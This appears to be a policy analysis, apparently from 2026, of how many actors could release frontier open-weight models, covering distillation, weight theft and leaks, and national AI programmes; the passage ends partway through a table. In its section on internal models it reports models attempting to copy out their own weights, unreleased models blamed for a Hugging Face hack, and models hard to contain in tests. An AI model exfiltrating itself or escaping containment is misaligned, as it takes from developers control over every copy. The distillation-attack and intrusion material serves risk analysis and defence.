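
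AI systems already do some of this work inside leading companies. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But OpenAI had post-trained many models before, and a newcomer would have to build the surrounding tools first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

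AI systems are also weak at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. This weakness matters less to a follower, which can see what has worked for the leaders. For now, a newcomer can probably use AI systems to manage with fewer engineers, but it would still need some people who have done a large training run before.

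### A cap or a delay

The evidence suggests that the need for skilled teams and tacit knowledge delays new entrants. The companies founded in 2023 took one and a half to two and a half years to get close to the frontier. These are the ones that succeeded, so a typical newcomer would take longer and might fail. Better software and AI assistance should shorten the time for companies that start now.

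The time a new team needs to gain experience matters more if the frontier is defined relative to the leading models than if it is a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross during the two years a team spends learning, but to catch up with the leaders, the team has to improve faster than they do. DeepSeek and Moonshot did this, so scarce talent does not stop the number of frontier developers from growing, even under the relative definition. It probably does keep that number well below the number of organisations with enough chips.

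A shortage of skilled staff reduces the chance of a release much less if it only delays new organisations than if it keeps them out permanently. Suppose that ten organisations have capable teams, that six more have the chips but no such team, and that each capable organisation independently has a 1% chance of releasing its weights in any year. If the six never find the staff, the chance of at least one release within five years is about 40%. If they need two years to build a team, the chance is about 50%, and if they need no time, it is about 55%.

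## Distillation as a way round compute-based counts

A developer short of chips or experienced staff can get some help from its competitors' models through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A count based on training compute includes the student's training run but not the teacher's, so it can miss an organisation that is close to the frontier. How often that happens depends on how much a student learns from distillation. American companies have reasons to exaggerate that amount, and Chinese companies have reasons to play it down.

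### From probabilities to text

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the name knowledge distillation to a method in which a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts. A teacher that classifies pictures might give a photograph an 80% chance of showing a husky, 19% a wolf and almost nothing a teapot. Those numbers teach the student more than the bare label "husky" would, because they also show that huskies look like wolves. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

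**L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ**

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Companies that sell access to a language model rarely reveal its full probabilities, so customers see mainly the text. Distillation now usually means training a student model to predict that text, just as it would any other document. This still works because the teacher model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a large enough sample of its text approximates them. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, are especially valuable because they give the student each step to learn from.

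A teacher model can also generate tasks for the student model and grade its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Some developers use a teacher to generate tens of thousands of tasks for training the student. Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to competitors distilling Claude against its terms of use.

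### What the compute record leaves out

Suppose a student with N active parameters trains on D₁ tokens of ordinary text and D₂ tokens written by a teacher. The rule of thumb gives its training compute as

**C = 6 × N × (D₁ + D₂)**

This formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the teacher's text adds very little to the total. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If each answer had 1,000 tokens, training a model the size of Kimi K3 on all of them would take about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or half a percent of the rough estimate for K3's total training compute.

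Buying the answers also costs little. A September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. In its first report on distillation, in February 2026, Anthropic traced about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens each and a deliberately high price of $100 per million tokens, these would have cost $15,000, and fifty times as many would have cost $750,000. The much larger cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is that of building the teacher models, which American companies paid.

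One could correct the count by multiplying the student's compute by a factor m for the help it received:

**effective compute = m × C**

With m = 3, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 10^25, which is the EU's threshold. But no reliable public estimate of m seems to exist, and it probably varies a lot between skills. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would count far too many developers as frontier, including anyone who trained a small model on a few thousand of Grok 4's answers. Testing the finished model works better, because its scores reflect any help from a teacher.

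### Allegations and replies

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It doesn't sell Claude in China, and it reported that the three companies had used resale services to get access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

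Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, described a much larger number of exchanges, nearly 200 million in five campaigns, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026).

| Company accused | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
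| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning |

In a letter to a House committee, which Mahmood dates in testimony to 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* also quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to those employees had disguised where their requests came from. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

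The American agencies went further than either company. In their advisory, they name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three companies in Anthropic's first report, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, although all three came out months after those models. DeepSeek may have used some of them for later updates. The agencies also state that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so it could have used that data in the final stages of training but hardly in the months of pre-training.

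DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times about a similar accusation in June, but the Chinese government has answered such claims. In July, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). In September, its commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, said distillation was a common practice that American companies also follow, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

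The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not address the allegations about fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account data, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls that would hurt them. Still, Mahmood notes that Google and xAI have made similar accusations, and the reports are specific enough that large-scale distillation very probably took place. It is much less clear how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor the agencies have measured its role in China's wider AI sector.

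### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but distillers had found ways to recover more of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) described early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's measures against distillation. Anthropic restricted changes to a conversation's history, stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk extraction that wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. These steps reduce Anthropic's revenue and sometimes inconvenience legitimate customers. Anthropic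 wants other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

The reduction is probably real, but it overstates how much harder distillation has become. It counts reasoning tokens, while student models can also learn from other text. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that defences look stronger than they are if nobody tests them after the student model gets further training. They published before Anthropic's announcement, so they did not test the new measures. Anthropic also can't easily count what it does not detect, such as conversations that a distiller buys from someone else's customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers that route much harder to stop than direct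 attacks.

### How much students learn

In experiments, the gains from distillation have ranged from almost none to very large, probably because the student models and the amounts of data differ so much. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from a teacher with 70 billion. The student's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 67.3% to 68.7%. That is about 19 more correct answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

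*The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that a real distiller might do better, because it can filter the answers it collects or give more weight to the most useful ones. It also argues that the problem extends beyond reasoning traces, since any richer output gives a student model more to learn from.

In DeepSeek's own work on R1, distillation gave a much better result than reinforcement learning alone and took far less computing, but the student model remained below its teacher. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, and R1 itself scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, which someone distilling Claude or GPT would not have.

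*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that distilled models have matched and sometimes surpassed their teachers. That is plausible for narrow tasks, especially when the student gets more training afterwards, but a few good scores do not show that a student has caught up in general. Even a White House memo that condemned distillation described the resulting products as appearing comparable on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. Open models lag by longer on private tests than on public ones, which fits that description, although ordinary tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern.

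*Hiding in Plain Sight* also notes that students often lose their teacher's safety training. If a developer publishes such a student, users may not even have to remove its safeguards.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security likewise concludes that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency. Both claims allow for other causes and are easier to defend than the agencies' description of distillation as the core of these companies' work.

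*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's outputs give a student an excellent start in reasoning, but that Chinese developers would not slow down very much without them. Most of the work is pre-training a large model beforehand and running reinforcement learning at scale afterwards, which a developer still has to do itself. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for the American claims.

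Anthropic's figures also suggest that distillation is far from sufficient. Alibaba accounts for most of the exchanges Anthropic reported, yet the strongest open models of 2026 came mainly from other companies. If copying Claude were the main source of success, Alibaba should have done better. The comparison is imperfect, because the other companies may have hidden their activity better or distilled other models.

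Judging by the lags discussed earlier, the leading open developers are 10 to 17 months closer to the frontier than their spending alone would predict. That is a rough upper limit on the time distillation saves them, because published research, better engineering and knowing which ideas have already worked also contribute. Distillation probably saves the strongest followers some months, and weaker ones more.

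### Followers and their teachers

Distillation increases the number of potential releasers mainly by making it cheaper to follow the leading developers. An organisation that can pre-train or download a decent model can improve it with a teacher model's outputs for much less than it would cost to discover the same skills by trial and error. A count of those able to release a dangerous model should therefore include some developers below a compute threshold.

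These followers need a teacher model they can query, which gives the leading companies some control over how many followers there are. But the teacher doesn't have to be American or closed. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* observes that the best open-weight models now serve as teachers too, so a developer can manage without Claude or GPT. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

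Banning accounts can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. If even one developer released the weights of a strong model while the others withheld theirs, the public would have that model and every weaker developer could distil from it indefinitely. This would increase the number of organisations able to make the next release.

A distilled student model can overtake its teacher only if its developer adds something the teacher lacks, such as more reinforcement learning or a better method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most compute, while others can copy them later. Distillation therefore makes the most difference to a count that uses a fixed threshold or allows a lag of several months, and adds few organisations to a count of those at the very front.

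### If the best models stay internal

Leading companies could try to prevent distillation by using their strongest models only in-house. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers a partial test of whether this would work, because it showed strong cyber abilities only five months after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, distilled the cyber skills of leading American models. If Zhipu did so without access to Mythos, weaker public models gave it enough help. But it may have obtained outputs from a restricted model, since Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos class.

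Keeping newer models internal would do little to limit the spread of capabilities that public models already have, because followers could still distill from those public models. To go beyond that level, followers would have to rely on their own research and computing, and their number would grow more slowly. Suppose that five leaders and five followers can all reach some high level of capability, and that each has the illustrative 5% annual chance of releasing its weights. The chance of at least one release in a year is 40%. If the followers can no longer reach that level, the chance falls to 23%, but it rises again once they catch up by other means.

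Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent developers because companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. The independents include Moonshot and DeepSeek, so a cut-off would temporarily slow some of the developers most likely to release weights.

Keeping the strongest models internal would also make the count harder to check, because outsiders can compare open models only with the closed models they can test. The measured gap between open and closed models could shrink while the real one grew, and a follower that seemed to have reached the frontier might be a year behind. Some of the hidden capability would still reach the public, because companies distil their large models into the smaller ones they sell, but a follower that wanted the internal model itself would have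 to steal its weights.

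## Stolen and leaked weights

An organisation that could never train a frontier model can still release one if it copies another developer's weights. The weights are files, and anyone who has them can publish them without a computing cluster or staff who have done a large training run. A count of the developers able to train frontier models therefore leaves out some of the actors who could release one.

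*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, says a thief would need only two more things to use a stolen model. The first is the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might work out from the weights. The second is hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who only wants to publish the files needs neither. Research know-how is harder to steal all at once because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, it is partly in code and documents and partly in people's heads.

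### What thieves do with a model

A theft leads to an open-weight release only if the weights become public. An intelligence agency would usually keep a stolen model secret, because publishing it would give up the advantage and might reveal how the agency got in. A criminal group could sell copies, or demand money from the developer and publish the weights if it refuses. An activist or an employee with a grievance may take the weights in order to publish them.

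The table shows how much these differences could matter for a single lab. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Thief | Yearly chance of theft | Chance that the weights become public | Yearly chance of a published leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Criminal group | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Insider or activist | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% |
| All | About 8.5% | | About 2% |

In this example, fewer than a quarter of thefts lead to an open release. Insiders and activists commit the fewest thefts but cause about two-thirds of the releases.

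The other thefts still add to the number of actors who could release the weights. A state that has stolen a model can later decide to release it, or lose its copy to another thief. A criminal's customers can each resell the files or post them online.

### LLaMA, Mistral and some stolen hacking tools

Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies had already spread, and within days a programmer was running a version on a laptop. Two American senators wrote to Meta in June to criticise how it had handled the release. In July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Nobody appears to have traced serious harm to the leak, but LLaMA was far weaker than today's models.

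In the second case, in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights were already public. The company let the leaked files stay online. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and "arguably two", and this is presumably the uncertain one.

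No later leak of a leading model's weights appears to be publicly confirmed. This is fairly good evidence that no others have been published, since a published leak would be hard to miss, but poor evidence that none have been secretly stolen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

Neither known leak seems to have required a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders. Developers that keep their weights in-house are less exposed to that kind of leak, so the two cases may be weak evidence of how likely their weights are to leak.

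Stolen government secrets may be a better comparison. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of hacking tools that a disgruntled programmer had taken from the CIA. The same year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the NSA. About a month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many experts suspected that Russian intelligence was behind the Shadow Brokers. If so, a state published what it had stolen, and the 2% in the table may be too low.

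A leaked model might reach fewer people than one its developer published. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large models mostly run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective. A reputable host would probably refuse to offer a stolen model, but a government or criminal group with its own chips could still run it.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class and all the weaker ones.

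| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Attacks that a top state can carry out more than 100 times a year |
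| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Years of work by the equivalent of 1,000 experts |

RAND's security levels rank attackers by ability, which has little to do with whether they would publish the weights. SL3 is meant to stop attackers such as disgruntled employees. SL2 does not cover them, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 mainly protect against states, which are more likely to keep stolen weights to themselves. Moving from SL2 to SL3 would therefore probably reduce the chance of a published leak more than moving from SL4 to SL5, although the second step is much harder.

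RAND's feasibility scores also describe a single operation, and a leading lab will face many. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeded.

Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. A 1.56-terabyte model like Kimi K3 would take almost five years to copy over a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second. The draft standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes physical limits of this kind.

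No leading lab appears to have published a rating of itself on RAND's scale. The closest public equivalent may be the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic put into force in May 2025. It is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the aim of SL3, but it does not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

The draft SL5 standard is indirect evidence that no lab had reached SL5, the top security level, by March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues, whose contributors include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, want labs to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Some of the work, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features, takes years. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

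### AI systems that break in

When RAND scored its attackers in 2024, it warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. AI systems have since become much better at breaking into networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulation, built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), of a small and weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published that December, reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security and no planted way in.

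AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the median successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168.

The test was easier than a real attack on a leading lab. It had no active defenders, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Models still fail at the hardest work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the "Elite" class.

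Real-world attacks have so far been less novel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. A lab with good basic security should resist most such attacks.

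AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in security. If the lag holds, people could download a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, and its safeguards would be easy to remove. A criminal group with such a model might be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states, and a lab that met the 2024 description of SL3 could no longer count on stopping them.

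Better intrusion tools help insiders less than outsiders, because insiders already have some access. If the yearly chance of theft by criminals in the earlier example tripled to 6% and nothing else changed, the chance of a published leak would rise from about 2% to about 3%. Labs can also use their own models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and they get the strongest models first.

### Stronger models inside the labs

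Someone who steals model weights might now get a much better model than any on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Most of its more than two dozen sources are anonymous, but both companies have published mathematical results from unreleased models.

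A leak of an internal model could immediately close the several-month gap between open and closed models, and would give the public abilities that even paying customers don't have. Leaks could therefore do more damage than voluntary releases, even if they are rarer.

An internal model is easier to isolate than one that serves customers, which has to be available online. The SL5 draft would put internal models on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in separate enclaves within it. But a stronger model is a more attractive target, and a lab that uses it for research may have to give many employees access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

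A model could also copy out its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to do this as an insider threat, although their first draft has no defences specific to it. The concern is no longer remote, since Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face to unreleased models and reports that the newest ones have been difficult to contain in internal tests. A model that got out would not necessarily become public, but its developer would no longer control every copy.

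### Leaks in the arithmetic

The basic formula, with n actors and a propensity p, covers only those that choose to publish. Leaks need a second term. Let m be the number of labs that keep their weights closed and q the yearly chance that someone publishes a stolen or leaked copy from each. If p is also a yearly chance and all these events are independent, then over t years

**P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt) × (1 − q)^(mt)**

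Suppose that no lab ever chooses to release its weights, so that p is zero, and that each of six closed labs has a 2% yearly chance of a published leak. Over three years, the chance of at least one is

**1 − 0.98^18 ≈ 30%**

The 2% is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. A yearly chance of 0.5% per lab would give about 9% over three years, and 5% would give about 60%.

The record so far does little to narrow that range. Since the LLaMA leak, six closed labs have gone a combined total of roughly 22 lab-years without a known published leak. If each lab's yearly chance of a leak were 2%, the probability of a record this clean would be about 64%. At 5% it would still be about 32%, and the record starts to look unlikely only at around 10%. Most of those lab-years also came before AI systems could break into a well-defended network.

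An agreement not to release weights can bring p, the chance of deliberate release, close to zero for the labs that sign it, but it doesn't reduce q, the chance of theft or leak, unless it also requires them to protect the weights. With six signatories and the illustrative 2% for q, the 30% chance of at least one theft or leak remains even if all six comply.

The labs' risks are also not fully independent. Several labs use the same chips and cloud providers, so one flaw could expose more than one of them. For a given q, this means a leak from at least one lab is somewhat less likely than the formula implies, but leaks from several at once are more likely. Openly releasing a model that is good at hacking would raise q for all the labs.

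## National AI programmes in middle powers

Several middle powers (here, countries other than the United States and China) now have sovereign AI programmes, which aim to secure AI that no foreign company or state can take away. A government can do this by paying for a model of its own, so these programmes could increase the number of actors able to release the weights of a frontier model.

Governments use the term "national AI programme" for four different activities. Some train a model from scratch. Others adapt a foreign open model, as a university in Abu Dhabi did in 2025 when it built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Many build data centres. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) describes the country's $880 billion technology plan, which covers chip factories, robots and 18.4 gigawatts of data centres. Some governments buy access to a model, as Estonia did when it arranged for its secondary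 schools to use ChatGPT.

A national programme adds a developer only if it trains a model from scratch. Publishing an adapted model usually adds little, because anyone could already download the original. Data centres make later training easier, but their owners mostly rent them out. A government that buys access to a model never holds its weights.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea has one of the most ambitious programmes and documents it unusually well. It began in June 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government organised it as a tournament, described in detail in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen consortia applied and the government chose five. For the first round it rented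 the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s and spent about $45 million on data. The total government budget is about $350 million, a fourteenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

The rules let a team copy a foreign design but require it to train every component itself, from scratch. In January 2026 the government disqualified Naver Cloud, which had otherwise done well enough to continue, because its model used Qwen's encoders, the parts that process images and sound. Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025, later joined as a replacement.

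All four remaining teams published their weights in July. The compute figures below come from the rule of thumb. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index, as reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

| Developer and model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | 47 |
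| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 37 |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 35 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 billion | No estimate | No estimate | 31 |

The model with the lowest estimated compute scored highest, which again suggests that compute and scores are only loosely related. K-EXAONE 2.0 would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is unlikely because LG built it by enlarging an earlier model. The programme's largest documented training run is probably SK Telecom's, for its previous model, A.X K1. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a compute budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days.

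Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national* (Lee, 2026). The government still eliminated Motif in August, because expert and user ratings counted for 60 of the 100 points. Eliminated teams lose their subsidy but keep their weights and experience, so the tournament, which was meant to produce two winners, has left South Korea with at least four organisations that can train a fairly strong model.

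None of them was at the frontier. In LG's own comparison, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 68.2 on a standard test of software repair, against 80.6 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K-EXAONE scored 18.3 and V4-Pro scored 37.7. LG then improved its model quickly. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) reports that after eight more weeks of training, version 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 71.6 for GLM-5.3, and scored a point lower than GLM-5.3 on web browsing. LG ran these tests itself and chose which to publicise. They don't measure skill at attacking software, where GLM-5.3 caused most concern, but they suggest that a Korean developer may be closer to the best Chinese open models than the earlier scores implied.

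### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

The programme's original target has become harder to reach. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government now accepts that the AI landscape has changed, particularly since Claude Mythos. The government plans to continue the competition with more emphasis on industrial uses, and to start a separate frontier project in March 2027.

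*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan for 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Companies would have to match the public money. The stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that the money is still a proposal and that the government will hold a new contest for it.

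These chips would make a large difference. If a Vera Rubin chip does about four times the work of an H100, which is probably conservative, and the developers achieve half of its peak speed, a six-month run would provide

**10,000 × (4 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (1.6 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP**

That is more than a hundred times the budget for A.X K1. The older programme could also produce a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Each of its two finalists is due to have 1,000 chips throughout 2027. If these are B200s, the type the government supplies now, a finalist could reach the threshold in three to seven months, depending on how efficiently it uses them.

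### The Gulf, Europe, India and Japan

The United Arab Emirates has been training its own models since before South Korea's programme began. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which made Falcon-180B, has since put some of its effort into specialised work. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduces its latest release, a small model for the Emirati dialect.

The larger Emirati models now come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. Its K2-V2, released in late 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. (The Emirati K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) In September 2026 the university followed it with K2 Horizon, a family of six that it bills as the world's largest "fully open" models (Combs, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, 2026).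 It published the training data and code as well as the weights (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026), which helps other developers more than the weights alone would.

Saudi Arabia has concentrated on data centres. Humain, owned by the state's investment fund, also develops the Arabic model ALLaM, but Aramco's Metabrain is still the only Saudi model estimated to have used more than 10^25 operations in training. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and the Emirati company G42. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in roughly a month. The Gulf states' hardware is therefore closer to the higher threshold than their models are, although both companies want many of the chips for paying customers.

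France relies mainly on a private company, Mistral. It has received money from the state investment bank, but most of its capital is private, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in 2025. President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, much of it for data centres and a large share of it from abroad.

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example of a model built as a public service. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on 4,096 Nvidia chips and published it in September 2025 with its data and code. It has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than for any of the Korean models with a compute estimate.

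India approved about $1.25 billion for its AI mission in 2024, part of which subsidises a shared pool of more than 38,000 chips. India's largest well-documented model, from the start-up Sarvam, has 105 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token. Japan has subsidised computing for many domestic developers. A project led by its National Institute of Informatics trained a model with 172 billion parameters in 2024. In December 2025 Japanese media reported plans for about ¥1 trillion of support over five years, partly to develop a much larger model.

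Joint European efforts have had far less money for training. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 organisations, started in 2025 with €37 million. EuroLLM, a separate project, produced a 22-billion-parameter model that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The EU wants to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. These would remove the hardware shortage but would not by themselves produce a European developer.

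The table uses the best-documented large run in each place. The last three columns show how many times more compute each run would have needed to reach 10^25, 10^26, and 5 × 10^26, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run.

| Place | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence | To 10^25 | To 10^26 | To Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Open weights, research use | Passed | 5× | 24× |
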